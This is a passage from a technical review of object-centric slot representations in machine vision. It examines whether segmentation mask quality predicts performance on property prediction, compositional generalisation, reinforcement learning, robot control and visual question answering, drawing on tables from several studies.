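The rank correlation between the models' segmentation scores on clean and changed images is 1 for noise, 0.77 for clouds and only 0.14 for the altered brightness curve, where the best model on clean images drops to fourth place. A segmentation score from clean images can therefore be a poor guide even to segmentation on changed images. The benchmark includes no downstream task, so it doesn't show how the changes affected the slots.

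Drenkow and Unberath also added a small share of corrupted images to the training data, which made the masks worse overall for most of the models. On clean test images, IODINE's score fell from 0.65 to 0.29, while SPACE's rose from 0.12 to 0.73. They trained only one model of each kind per condition, so a failed training run could account for much of these large changes. They suggest that models trained to reconstruct images also learn to reproduce the corruption, which makes them worse at finding objects.

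### Retraining the downstream model

When property prediction gets worse after a shift, the slot may have lost information about the property, or it may still contain that information in a form the downstream model has not learned to use.

Suppose that on the original images one number in each slot equals twice the object's horizontal position, and the downstream model has learned to halve it. After a shift, the number might equal twice the position plus one. The old downstream model would then be wrong about every object, but a new one would quickly learn to subtract one before halving. If the number were instead 0.7 wherever the object is, no downstream model could recover the position from it. Retraining the downstream model on changed images, with the slots still frozen, distinguishes the two cases. A few new labels could be enough to repair the first kind of failure, whereas the second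 requires a new object-centric model.

When Dittadi and colleagues retrained their downstream models in this way, accuracy did not improve significantly for single odd objects. For changes to the whole scene, it rose slightly but stayed below its original level. Larger downstream networks gave similar results, so the missing information was not just slightly harder to extract. They concluded that the shifts had damaged the representation itself, because the encoder was processing images unlike any it had trained on.

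The result for single objects is weaker evidence than it seems. During retraining, Dittadi and colleagues excluded the odd objects, both when pairing slots with objects and when training on the labels, because the slots of odd objects might be inaccurate and distort the training. So even the retrained model had never been trained on the slot of an odd object, and it had little chance of learning a changed code like the "plus one" in the example.

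The whole-scene changes are a better test because the retraining there used every object. But some of the lost accuracy may be due to information missing from the changed images. A grey square hides parts of objects, and cropping removes whatever was near the edge, so no representation could restore full accuracy. Training a network with labels directly on the changed images would show how much was recoverable. This is less of a problem in crowded scenes, although ten objects hide one another more than six do.

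### Familiar properties in new combinations

Some shifts introduce something the model has never encountered, such as a triangle or a Hokusai texture. A subtler kind only combines familiar properties in new ways. For instance, a model trained on red cubes and blue balls might be tested on blue cubes. Researchers call success on such tests compositional generalisation, one of the main benefits people expect from representing objects separately.

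Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, tested unseen combinations of properties on images of single objects. They trained Slot Attention on rendered scenes in which a pill shape appeared in only half of the colours, then showed it pills in the other half. It reconstructed them almost perfectly, with a mean error of 9.8, against 180 for an autoencoder without slots. Below about 20, a reconstruction of these images tends to look the same as the original. The model reconstructed hearts at unseen angles less well. Montero and colleagues suspected that a heart turned to a new angle contains local features, such as the dip at the top, that the model had never reconstructed in that orientation.

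To remove this obstacle, they built a dataset from the twelve pentominoes, shapes made of five squares joined at their edges. These all have straight lines and right angles, so a new rotation of one shape contains few local features that the others lack. They withheld half of the rotations for four of the shapes and trained a simplified model with a single slot, which separates the shape from the background. The model reconstructed unseen combinations of shape and rotation well, with an error of 2.2 compared with 1.1 on familiar ones. But a classifier trained to name the shape from the slot was only 49.9% accurate on unseen combinations, compared with 97.7% on familiar ones.

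The decoder could draw the right shape from the slot, so the slot contained the shape information. The classifier had learned to extract it only for the rotations in its training data, so it needed training on the others too. This is the "plus one" case, in which retraining helps. Each experiment used one training run and a model with only one slot, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the experiments show that a model can pick out an object and redraw it accurately while a downstream model misidentifies it half the time.

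### Slots against dense features

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of unseen combinations, *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, in which they tested models on questions about images. They generated three synthetic worlds and treated each possible combination of properties as one kind of object. In each world, they reserved 20% of the combinations for testing and trained the models on progressively smaller shares of the rest.

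| World | Objects | Properties that vary | Possible combinations | Share seen in training (easy, medium, hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | textured solids | shape, size, material | 192 | 80%, 40%, 20% |
| Super-CLEVR | vehicles | shape, size, material, colour, texture | 2,688 | 10%, 5%, 1% |
| MOVi-C | household items and toys | shape, size | 108 | 80%, 40%, 20% |

The shares for Super-CLEVR are lower because the original ones turned out to be too easy. Each image shows three to six objects, and each training set has 40,000 images with about 42 questions per image. The downstream model is a transformer that receives the question and the image representation and selects an answer from a fixed list. The small version has two layers and the larger one has five.

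The main comparison is between DINOv2, which represents an image densely as 256 patch vectors, and DINOSAURv2, which condenses the same features into seven slots. Kapl and colleagues trained a separate DINOSAURv2 on each training set, so the slot model had not seen the reserved combinations either. To control for the size of the representation, they also reduced the DINOv2 features to seven vectors with k-means clustering and, separately, with a cross-attention layer that learns seven weighted averages of the patches while the downstream model trains. The table shows percentage accuracy on the unseen combinations in CLEVRTex.

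| Input to the downstream model | Small: easy | medium | hard | Larger: easy | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 42.1 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| DINOv2, 256 vectors | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| DINOSAURv2, 7 slots | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| k-means, 7 vectors | 53.0 | 49.8 | 46.9 | 52.7 | 49.0 | 46.4 |
| Cross-attention, 7 vectors | 68.4 | 54.1 | 47.7 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 53.8 |
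| True object properties | 94.6 | 89.0 | 70.2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 |

In CLEVRTex, slots beat the dense features by 7.0, 12.3 and 5.6 points at the three levels of difficulty with the small downstream model. With the larger one, the differences were −2.9, +3.0 and +0.1 points. CLEVRTex was the most favourable of the three worlds to slots. In the other two, the difference ranged from −0.3 to +1.6 points with the small downstream model and from −3.5 to +0.4 with the larger one. Kapl and colleagues repeated the experiment with SigLIP2, another pretrained vision network, and found the same pattern.

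Slots do not solve the problem. With the larger downstream model, accuracy on unseen combinations fell by 27 points between the easy and hard levels for slots and by 30 for dense features, while accuracy on familiar combinations stayed near 90%. Even a downstream model that received the true properties of every object dropped from 99.2% to 76.2% (last row of the table). Better masks or slots would not fix that part of the failure, because the input was already perfect and the error came from a downstream model that had learned from too few combinations.

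### Is grouping enough?

Like Slot Attention, k-means turns 256 patches into seven vectors, but its results were far worse. On the hard level, k-means scored only about five points higher than answering without seeing the image. Grouping the patches into seven clusters is therefore not enough to produce useful vectors. Kapl and colleagues needed 128 vectors, from clusterings that ranged from one group to 64, to bring k-means close to the original dense features. They suggest that averaging without further training cannot compress an image so drastically.

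The clusters may be part of the problem, as well as the averaging. K-means groups patches with similar features regardless of their location, so two cubes of the same material could easily end up in one cluster. In Dey and colleagues' experiments on photographs, averages of DINOv2 features within a slot model's masks predicted category and position about as well as the slots did, or better. This suggests that averaging can work when the regions are good, although naming an object is easier than answering questions about several textured ones. Without mask scores for the clusters, it is hard to separate the effect of poor clusters from the effect of averaging.

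The cross-attention result is more favourable to slots. The slots did better at every level with both downstream models, even though they were learned without labels and the cross-attention layer was trained on the questions and answers. However, DINOSAURv2 had also trained on the unlabelled images of each world, which the original DINOv2 had not, and some of its advantage may come from this extra training.

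Slots had the clearest advantage when resources were limited. On the easy level of Super-CLEVR, the larger downstream model needed 1.5 times as much computation with dense features to match its best accuracy with slots. With three times as much, dense features were 3.5 points more accurate, but on the hard level they were still less accurate than slots. These comparisons exclude the computation used to train the slot model. On the easy level of MOVi-C, slots were better at every sample size with the small downstream model. With the larger one, dense features were better only when all 40,000 images were used. The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. About 16,000 images from the easy level, which has the most combinations of properties, usually worked as well as all 40,000 from the medium level.

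Kapl and colleagues compared kinds of representation but reported no segmentation scores, even in their appendix. Their results are evidence that slots can help with unseen combinations of properties, but not that slots with better masks help more. They came closest to testing segmentation when they varied the number of slots on CLEVRTex.

| Slots | Small: easy | medium | hard | Larger: easy | medium | hard |
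|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.2 | 63.6 | 51.2 | 71.9 | 65.3 | 51.0 |
| 7 | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| 9 | 80.0 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 83.6 | 74.1 | 56.0 |
| 11 | 79.7 | 73.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 | 74.3 | 56.8 |

Seven slots are exactly enough for six objects and a background. With five, the model has to merge some of these in the fuller scenes, and accuracy drops by 4 to 11 points. With eleven, it probably splits some objects or the background, but accuracy rises slightly in all six columns. On the easy level with the larger downstream model, the eleven-slot version slightly outperforms the dense features.

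If the extra slots do split objects, FG-ARI would fall while usefulness rose, as seems to have happened with 144 slots on photographs. Merging objects would then do more harm than splitting them, which makes sense for a transformer because it can reassemble an object from its pieces. For this use, a score that mainly penalised merging would probably be a better guide than FG-ARI.

A simpler method is also available to someone who has labelled questions, who can rank representations for unseen combinations fairly well by their accuracy on familiar ones. Across all the representations and downstream models, the correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9. It was this high partly because the inputs varied widely, from k-means to the true properties, so the method may be less helpful for choosing between two good slot models.

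### Photographs

Synthetic worlds allow exact control over which combinations a model has seen, which is nearly impossible with photographs. Singh and colleagues came closest to a comparable test on real images. They ran their 3- and 7-billion-parameter language models on benchmarks including OOD-CV, which contains photographs with unusual textures and backgrounds, and SugarCrepe, in which a model must choose between an image's true caption and one that differs in a detail, such as two swapped attributes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a baseline in which random noise replaces the image.

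| Image representation | OOD-CV, 3B | OOD-CV, 7B | SugarCrepe, 3B | SugarCrepe, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 51.0 | 51.0 | 49.4 | 53.3 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 55.2 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 81.2 |
| DINOv2 (dense) | 58.0 | 58.4 | 82.1 | 88.1 |

FT-DINOSAUR, which Dey and colleagues call FT-DINO, has the better masks of the two slot models, but which model performs better on these benchmarks depends on the language model. On OOD-CV, FT-DINOSAUR leads by 1.3 points with the smaller language model and trails by 3.4 with the larger one. On SugarCrepe, it trails with the smaller and leads with the larger. Neither segmentation quality nor a test with a single language model predicts which slot model will do better.

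Singh and colleagues describe most slot models as competitive with DINOv2 on OOD-CV and take this as a sign of robustness. This is weak evidence because DINOv2 scores only about seven points above random noise, so even a poor model would score close to DINOv2. On SugarCrepe, where the image matters much more, both slot models are clearly worse than the dense features. This reverses the CLEVRTex result with the small downstream model and fits the pattern that dense features gain from a large downstream model with plenty of varied training data.

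Results are also mixed for agents that act in changed scenes. Nazirjonov and colleagues found that planners using slots and planners using dense DINO features both handled new colours fairly well but failed when objects changed shape. In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026), slots made robot policies more robust to changes in lighting and texture, but the policies remained sensitive to clutter.

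## Reinforcement learning and robot control

An agent acting in a scene needs a representation of whatever affects the outcome of its actions, such as the locations of the target and any obstacles. A network must also be able to learn to use that representation from very little feedback, because in reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) a whole episode may yield a single reward.

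Property prediction is easier than reinforcement learning because every training image comes with labels for its objects, so slots that work well for it could still be hard for an agent to learn from. Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* by training agents on the same tasks with either pretrained slots or one of several other representations.

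### The 2023 benchmark

Four of the five tasks take place in simple two-dimensional scenes, where the agent moves a red ball up, down, left or right among coloured shapes.

- **Object goal:** reach the blue square without touching any of three other objects.
- **Object interaction:** push the blue square into a marked area, past two other objects.
- **Object comparison:** touch the only one of four objects that has no duplicate.
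- **Property comparison:** touch the object whose colour or shape is unique.

The agent gets a reward only when it succeeds. In the fifth task, a robot finger has to touch a blue cube before it touches anything else.

For the 2D tasks, Yoon and colleagues pretrained SLATE, IODINE and two sizes of Slot Attention on a million random scenes. The alternatives represented the image as one vector or as one vector per fixed region. Some of these encoders were also pretrained, while others learned end to end, with the agent's rewards training the encoder as well as the rest of the agent. A pooling network then combined the vectors into one for the policy, the network that picks the action. For slots and regions, the pooling network was a transformer. Every agent learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million steps, with three random seeds. The table gives average success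 rates in per cent.

| Representation | Object goal | Object interaction | Object comparison | Property comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True object properties | 97.4 | 79.5 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
| SLATE slots | 98.5 | 78.7 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Slot Attention slots | 98.3 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 94.7 |
| Larger Slot Attention | 98.6 | 4.7 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| IODINE slots | 91.6 | 0.3 | 69.8 | 62.4 |
| One vector, end to end (CNN) | 98.7 | 78.4 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
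| One vector, pretrained (VAE) | 67.4 | 34.0 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Regions, end to end (CNN) | 97.6 | 29.1 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Patches, pretrained (masked autoencoder) | 90.1 | 4.9 | 21.6 | 21.9 |
| Several vectors, end to end (several CNNs) | 97.4 | 49.0 | 53.7 | 56.7 |

Slots clearly outperform the alternatives when the agent has to compare objects. Agents with a single vector from a convolutional network (CNN) or with fixed regions did no better than touching one of the four objects at random, which would succeed about a quarter of the time. Slots did no better than a plain CNN at reaching a fixed goal, where the CNN only has to learn what a blue square looks like. But with six objects instead of four, the CNN's success rate dropped from 98.5% to 74.6%, while SLATE's dropped only from 97.9% to 95.0%.

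The failure of the patch representation seems to conflict with the results of Kapl and colleagues, whose downstream model could use dense features to answer questions about several objects at once. But that model learned from a large set of labelled questions, which provide far more feedback than the occasional rewards an agent gets. The patches also came from a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, rather than from a strong general-purpose network such as DINOv2. So the failure doesn't show that dense features in general are unsuitable for comparing objects.

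Slots also helped agents cope with some changes. In the object comparison task, the SLATE agent, which had trained with four objects, succeeded 95.0% of the time with four and 92.3% with six. When the researchers replaced both familiar colours with new ones, it succeeded 64.7% of the time. The success rate of the agent given the objects' true properties fell from 93.3% to 18.3%, because it received each colour as an arbitrary index number and had never seen the new numbers.

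### Good masks without good control

Yoon and colleagues chose simple scenes on purpose, so that the slot models would segment them well and poor masks would not confuse the comparison. Even so, three of the four slot models failed almost completely at the pushing task. An appendix gives segmentation and property-prediction scores for all four models on images from each task. These are the figures for pushing:

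| Model | FG-ARI | Position ($R^2$) | Colour accuracy (%) | Success at pushing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLATE | 0.919 | 0.875 | 99.1 | 78.7 |
| Slot Attention | 0.936 | 0.741 | 88.0 | 0.0 |
| Larger Slot Attention | 0.919 | 0.899 | 98.8 | 4.7 |
| IODINE | 0.926 | 0.858 | 98.9 | 0.3 |

The agent that used the best segmentation model never succeeded. The larger Slot Attention model matches SLATE on FG-ARI and colour and slightly beats it on position, but its agent succeeded less than a tenth as often as SLATE's. Neither the masks nor the information in the slots explains that gap.

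The pooling network accounts for part of this result. Yoon and colleagues repeated the pushing task with other ways of combining the vectors. Deep Sets processes each vector separately and then merges the outputs, a relation network processes the vectors in pairs, and an MLP (a plain feed-forward network) takes them as one long list.

| Success at pushing (%) | Transformer | Deep Sets | Relation network | MLP |
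|---|---|---|---|---|
| True object properties | 2.7 | 69.7 | 31.7 | 79.5 |
| SLATE | 78.7 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| Larger Slot Attention | 4.7 | 27.3 | 8.7 | not tested |

With a transformer, even an agent that received the true properties of every object succeeded only 2.7% of the time, so failing this task is poor evidence that a representation lacks something. Yoon and colleagues suspect that SLATE's slots suit a transformer because SLATE learned them with a transformer decoder.

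The choice of pooling network matters for comparisons too. When the researchers replaced SLATE's transformer with an MLP, success at object comparison fell from 97.9% to 23.8%, no better than guessing, although the slots and masks were the same. An MLP relies on each input position having a fixed meaning, but slots come in no fixed order. On the goal task, the same change reduced performance by less than ten points.

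Yoon and colleagues also found that segmentation scores correlate negatively with success across the four slot models on every 2D task. Their published scores give rank correlations of about −0.6 for object goal, −0.95 for interaction, −0.4 for object comparison and −0.8 for property comparison. Taken at face value, this would mean that better masks make agents perform worse.

This negative correlation is weak evidence. The researchers made segmentation easy, so on any one task the four models' FG-ARI scores lie within 0.02 of one another, which leaves little variation to correlate with success. With only four models, a rank correlation of −0.8 or lower would occur by chance one time in six. The four tasks are not independent tests, because the models rank in almost the same order by FG-ARI on all of them. On the goal task, three of the four success rates are within 0.3 percentage points,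 so their order is probably noise. The experiment does show that good masks are not sufficient for good control.

Property prediction did not consistently track the agents' success either. On the goal task, Slot Attention's slots gave a position $R^2$ of 0.512, against 0.858 for SLATE, but the two agents did equally well. This is probably because the agent only has to get close to the target. IODINE had both the lowest colour accuracy on that task (65.8%) and the lowest success rate, which makes sense because the agent recognises its target partly by colour.

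### Faulty masks with good control

The robot task shows the opposite. The scene contains a three-fingered robot and several coloured cubes. The agent controls the joints of one finger but is not given their positions, so it has to locate the finger from the image. SLATE's masks were visibly faulty, sometimes splitting objects between slots and failing to capture the finger accurately. The SLATE agent still learned faster than agents with a CNN or a VAE and reached a higher final success rate. Yoon and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of an agent given the true state of the scene.

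Perfect masks are therefore not necessary for this task. The agent with the true state did not do clearly better, as it should have if the slots had lost much that the slot-based agent needed. But SLATE was the only slot model in the experiment, and the researchers judged its masks by eye rather than scoring them. It is unknown how much worse the masks could have been before the agent failed, or whether a task that involved comparing the cubes would have required better masks.

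### Planning with slots

The agents so far learned a policy directly from rewards. A different approach is to use a world model to search for actions that lead to a goal. The user supplies an image of the goal, and the planner turns it into slots. It then samples many sequences of actions, predicts the slots that each would produce, keeps the best sequences and samples new ones near them. With $K$ slots, the cost of a sequence is typically

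$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat z_k - z_k^{\text{goal}} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat z_k$ is the predicted content of slot $k$ and $z_k^{\text{goal}}$ its content in the goal image.

With this formula, masks must also be consistent over time, with each object keeping the same slot. If slot 2 holds the block now but the background in the goal image, the difference between the two vectors does not measure how far the block has to move. For this reason, Nazirjonov and colleagues used video versions of FG-ARI and mBO, which give a lower score when an object changes slots between frames. They found an almost linear relation between these scores and planning success on the task with the T-shaped block. Because the scores measure both segmentation and tracking, scores for single images might have predicted success less well.

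They also tested VideoSAUR, a version of DINOSAUR for video, whose slots broke objects up and mixed them with the background. Its planner still succeeded 74.7% of the time, against 84.7% for SlotContrast, which had clean masks. Giving the VideoSAUR planner the pusher's own position and training the world model to fill in hidden slots made up the difference, raising its success rate to 85.3%. The masks may not account for all of the original ten-point gap, because VideoSAUR's slots also swap objects over time, and the planner has to match them to the goal again at every step.

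In Nazirjonov and colleagues' second task, a robot arm moves a cube. They attribute the early plateau on this task to the mask scores, which depend mostly on the large, easily segmented arm and very little on the small cube that decides the outcome. Another possible reason is that random actions already succeed 48% of the time, compared with 2% for the T-shaped block, which leaves less room for better slots to improve results.

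Donninelli and Panizon (2026), in *GOLeWM*, obtained a very different result with the same T-shaped block. They trained the slots and the world model together, without reconstructing images. One part of their training objective encourages each slot to cover the same kind of content in every image. Without it, the masks overlapped more and separated objects from the background less clearly, but planning success fell only from 98.3% to 97.0%. Changing how the prediction error trains the encoder also made the masks less distinct, and success was still 97.7%. When they removed a second network that predicts how the scene as a whole will change, success fell to 56.0%.

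Each of these figures comes from one training run, and Donninelli and Panizon give no segmentation scores. They say their examples cannot establish whether mask quality correlates with success. Still, the result is compatible with the earlier correlation. The SlotContrast copies ranged from barely to fully trained, whereas all the GOLeWM versions with changed masks were already close to the maximum. GOLeWM also starts its slots from the same learned vectors in every image, which may be enough to keep each object in its slot even when the masks are blurred.

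The masks may also have mattered so little because the information in a slot was not confined to the region under its mask. Linear predictions from the GOLeWM slot that covered the pusher matched the pusher's true position almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.999), but predictions from the same slot also matched the block's position fairly well (0.873).

Slots worked well for planning overall. Across four tasks, Donninelli and Panizon report an average success rate of 92.9% when the planner compares slots and 83.1% when it compares a single vector for the whole scene, taken from the same trained model. DINO-WM, which plans with dense DINOv2 features, has a published average of 84.8%. A version of Donninelli and Panizon's slot model that learned by reconstructing images averaged only 82.3%, lower than both alternatives, so how the model learned its slots mattered about as much as having them.

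### Tasks with several objects

The advantage that Yoon and colleagues found for comparing objects also appears in more realistic scenes. In *SOLD*, Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024) built an agent that learns a world model over slots and practises in the futures the model predicts. They tested it on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, using three random seeds. In four tasks, the target is usually a red object or the reddest one. In the other four, the agent has to find the odd one out. The table gives average success rates in per cent. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 are two leading agents without slots.

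| Agent | Target is red or reddest | Target is the odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 89.4 | 74.6 |
| SOLD with an ordinary encoder instead of slots | 55.1 | 6.9 |
| DreamerV3 | 81.7 | 33.1 |
| TD-MPC2 | 84.2 | 17.3 |

Comparing SOLD with its version without slots probably exaggerates the value of slots, though it seems the fairest comparison. The version without slots is a weak agent that lifted a red block only 22.9% of the time, while DreamerV3, which also has no slots, managed 96.7%. DreamerV3 also beat SOLD at pushing and lifting red blocks, and came within about eleven percentage points of it at pushing the odd one out. SOLD's largest lead over the two established agents was at reaching for the odd one out, a task that needs little skill with the arm but a lot of comparison between objects. SOLD succeeded 91.8% of the time, and the better of the two established agents only 31.4%.

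Mosbach and colleagues inspected the masks visually. Most slots held one object, and three held different parts of the robot. If the ground-truth masks treated the robot as one object, FG-ARI would penalise that split, although the split evidently didn't harm the agent's performance much.

They first trained the slot model on videos of random movements, in which the robot almost never lifts a block. When they froze the model after that stage, blocks dissolved in its reconstructions as soon as the arm picked them up. Continued training during the task fixed this. A mask score computed on images of random behaviour would have missed the problem, because those images rarely show a lifted block. The same concern applies to Yoon and colleagues' segmentation scores, which came from images collected by a random policy. In the pushing task, such images probably include few successful pushes.

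In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) represented an image as a set of particles rather than slots. Each particle has a position, a size, a depth, a transparency and a vector for the appearance of the area around it. A transformer compares the particles in the current images with those in the goal images and chooses how a robot arm should push the cubes. An agent given a single vector for each image also succeeded with one cube but learned nothing with two or more, while the particle agent could handle three.

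Their hardest comparison used three cubes that had to end up side by side, so moving one could disturb another. The transformer agent succeeded 96.3% of the time with the true positions of the cubes and 71.0% of the time with particles from images. An older method that handles one cube at a time reached 71.6%, even with the true positions. Imperfect perception therefore lowered the transformer agent's success rate by about 25 percentage points, and the older method lost about as much by ignoring how the cubes affect one another. After training with three cubes, the particle agent could also push six to their goals, and its average reward fell roughly linearly as the number of cubes grew.

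The studies of SOLD and the particle agent don't show whether better masks would have helped. Each used one kind of object representation throughout, so task success could not be compared across masks of different quality.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Much of the work on real robots uses imitation learning, in which the policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations. Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues (2025) gave such policies frozen features from a range of vision models in *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation*. They tested the policies in two simulators and on a cheap real robot arm with five household tasks, such as folding and opening a drawer. They then added distracting objects, new textures and new lighting. The table shows success rates in per cent for one simulator, MetaWorld, and for the real arm. "Changed" is the average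 over the three kinds of change.

| Representation | MetaWorld: familiar | changed | Real arm: familiar | changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (dense) | 76 | 10 | 50 | 21 |
| DINOv2 (dense) | 71 | 18 | 22 | 1 |
| Theia (dense) | 75 | 47 | 32 | 28 |
| DINOSAUR, trained on photographs | 73 | 46 | 40 | 27 |
| DINOSAUR, trained on robot data | 76 | 49 | 44 | 33 |
| VideoSAUR, trained on web video | 63 | 41 | 60 | 40 |
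| VideoSAUR, trained on robot data | 76 | 50 | 72 | 44 |

The most informative comparison is between DINOv2 and DINOSAUR, because DINOSAUR's slots here summarise DINOv2 features. The two performed about equally well in familiar MetaWorld scenes, but in changed scenes slots raised the success rate from 18% to 46%. Theia, a network that combines several vision models, did nearly as well as the best slots in changed MetaWorld scenes and clearly better when there were distracting objects (65% against 49%). Slots therefore made DINOv2 features much more robust, but the choice of features mattered about as much. The real-arm results come from ten attempts per task, or 50 in all under familiar conditions, so differences of a few points mean little.

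The slots improved when their training images resembled the robot's surroundings. Training on robot data raised VideoSAUR's average by 10 to 13 points in all three environments. Better segmentation may have led to better control, but Chapin and colleagues did not score the masks, so the gain could equally have come from better slot contents under similar masks. They did notice that some slots covered meaningless pieces of background, and that in some failures a slot captured a distracting object.

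*STORM* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) evaluates a later system from the same laboratory on both segmentation and robot control. The system starts each slot from the name of an object, such as a noun in the robot's instructions, and trains the slots to match those names. On Pascal VOC photographs, STORM's FG-ARI was 45.8 out of 100, against 24.6 for DINOSAUR, but its mBO for individual objects was only slightly higher (40.6 against 39.5). On COCO, the FG-ARI gap was much smaller (44.1 against 40.3). STORM's policies also did better than policies that used existing slot models.

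The better segmenter was thus also the more useful model, at least when segmentation is measured by FG-ARI. But the masks were scored on everyday photographs, while the robot worked in other scenes, and the slots were trained further for those scenes. The names given to STORM also identify which objects matter for the task, which could improve control even if its masks were no better than DINOSAUR's.

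### Agents that use the masks themselves

STORM also differs from most slot models in that it passes information from each mask, such as its centre, to the policy along with the slot. Chapin and colleagues report that this improves control. In such a system, a misplaced mask gives the robot a wrong location even if the slot itself is accurate, which is a direct reason to expect segmentation quality to matter.

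*Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) describes an agent that depends on masks even more directly, although it has no slots. Its world model learns to reconstruct only the parts of the image that a segmentation model has marked as relevant, so it doesn't have to model moving backgrounds. The researchers compared masks from two segmentation models with the true masks, and plotted mask quality during training against the agent's later performance. Better masks tended to produce better agents, because when a mask leaves out part of the robot's body, the world model learns to leave it out too. One exception was a task in which a simulated figure has to run. All the masks for this task were good, every version of the agent performed close to the best possible level, and slightly noisy masks led to marginally better performance than perfect ones.

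## Answering questions about images

Answering questions about an image tests much more of what a representation contains than having a robot push one block, which requires information about only a few objects. The questions can be about any object in the image, and they often require comparing several objects, for example to determine whether there are fewer balls than large cylinders.

Two studies have compared mask quality with answer accuracy. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to answer questions, while Singh and colleagues connected slots to pretrained language models. Both concluded that segmentation scores are a poor guide to usefulness. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because each study compared only a few slot models, and one unusual model causes much of the mismatch between mask quality and accuracy.

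### Fifteen representations and 684 downstream models

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues compared 15 kinds of representation. Six came from networks pretrained on large image collections, including a masked autoencoder (MAE), DINOv2 and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Two came from convolutional encoders trained together with the downstream model. The researchers trained the other seven without labels on each dataset's images, using a VAE and six slot models: MONet, SPACE, Slot Attention, STEVE, DINOSAURv2 and ResNet Slot Attention, a version of Slot Attention with a larger encoder and learned starting slots.

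A pretrained language network first turns the question into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word. The system labels each vector as coming from either the image or the question, adds one extra trainable vector, and passes them all through a transformer. The extra vector gathers information from the others, and a small network converts its final value into a probability for each possible answer. The study used transformers of 2, 5 and 15 layers, and covering all the combinations meant training 684 downstream models. Repeating the study would take about 13 years on one graphics processor.

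For the three synthetic datasets, CLEVR, Multi-dSprites and CLEVRTex, a program generated up to 50 questions per image from nine templates. The questions ask how many objects fit a description, whether one exists, which of two groups is larger, whether two objects share a property, or what property an object has. The other two datasets, VQA-v2 and GQA, contain questions about photographs. From VQA-v2, the researchers kept only questions whose answer is yes, no or a number from 0 to 14. GQA has 1,834 possible answers.

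The table shows accuracy in per cent with the 15-layer transformer for the main representations.

| Representation | CLEVR | Multi-dSprites | CLEVRTex | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (dense) | 98.9 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 51.3 |
| MAE (dense) | 99.0 | 97.1 | 91.1 | 47.1 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 51.1 |
| STEVE | 96.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 41.6 |
| ResNet Slot Attention | 96.2 | 91.6 | 67.6 | 40.8 |
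| Slot Attention | 92.5 | 95.4 | 55.3 | not reported |
| SPACE | 96.8 | 90.0 | 54.2 | not reported |
| MONet | 85.7 | 90.9 | not reported | not reported |
| VAE (one vector) | 54.5 | 76.8 | 51.9 | not reported |

Slots did far better than a VAE's single vector on the two simpler datasets. In an extra experiment on Multi-dSprites, a VAE with a 20-layer transformer, eight times as many images and five times as many training steps still did worse than Slot Attention with a two-layer transformer. On CLEVRTex, however, Slot Attention and SPACE did little better than the VAE, and on photographs only DINOSAURv2, which builds on pretrained features, did about as well as the dense representations.

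How DINOSAURv2 compared with DINOv2 depended on the size of the downstream model, as it did when Kapl and colleagues tested unseen combinations of properties. On VQA-v2, larger transformers overfitted the small training set. The two-layer transformer answered 61.3% of questions correctly from DINOSAURv2's seven slots and 58.4% from DINOv2's 256 patch vectors.

On the synthetic datasets, the representations ranked in nearly the same order for every type of question, with average rank correlations between question types of 0.88 to 0.98, so the mix of questions has little effect on the ranking. The mix matters more on GQA, where all nine representations tested scored between 60.8% and 63.3% on questions that require logical inference. The downstream model could evidently answer many of these from the wording alone, so they are a poor test of the slots.

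### Segmentation scores and accuracy

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues concluded that neither ARI nor reconstruction error predicts performance on these questions well. They based the conclusion about segmentation mainly on CLEVRTex, where STEVE had a poor ARI and the worst reconstruction error of the slot models, but the second-best accuracy. ResNet Slot Attention had the second-best ARI, but its accuracy was 19 points below STEVE's.

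ResNet Slot Attention is a weaker counterexample than its low accuracy suggests. It ranks third in accuracy among the five slot models tested on CLEVRTex, one place below its rank by ARI. STEVE's two ranks differ more. If STEVE had the lowest ARI of the five and the other four models ranked in the same order on both measures, the rank correlation would be 0.4 with STEVE and 1 without it.

An appendix covers the other synthetic datasets and describes the CLEVRTex result more mildly than the main text. The table summarises how, according to the appendix, each score relates to accuracy with the 15-layer transformer.

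| Dataset | ARI | SC and mSC | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | slight correlation | none | none |
| Multi-dSprites | none | none | none |
| CLEVRTex | weak correlation | weak correlation | models with higher error answered better |

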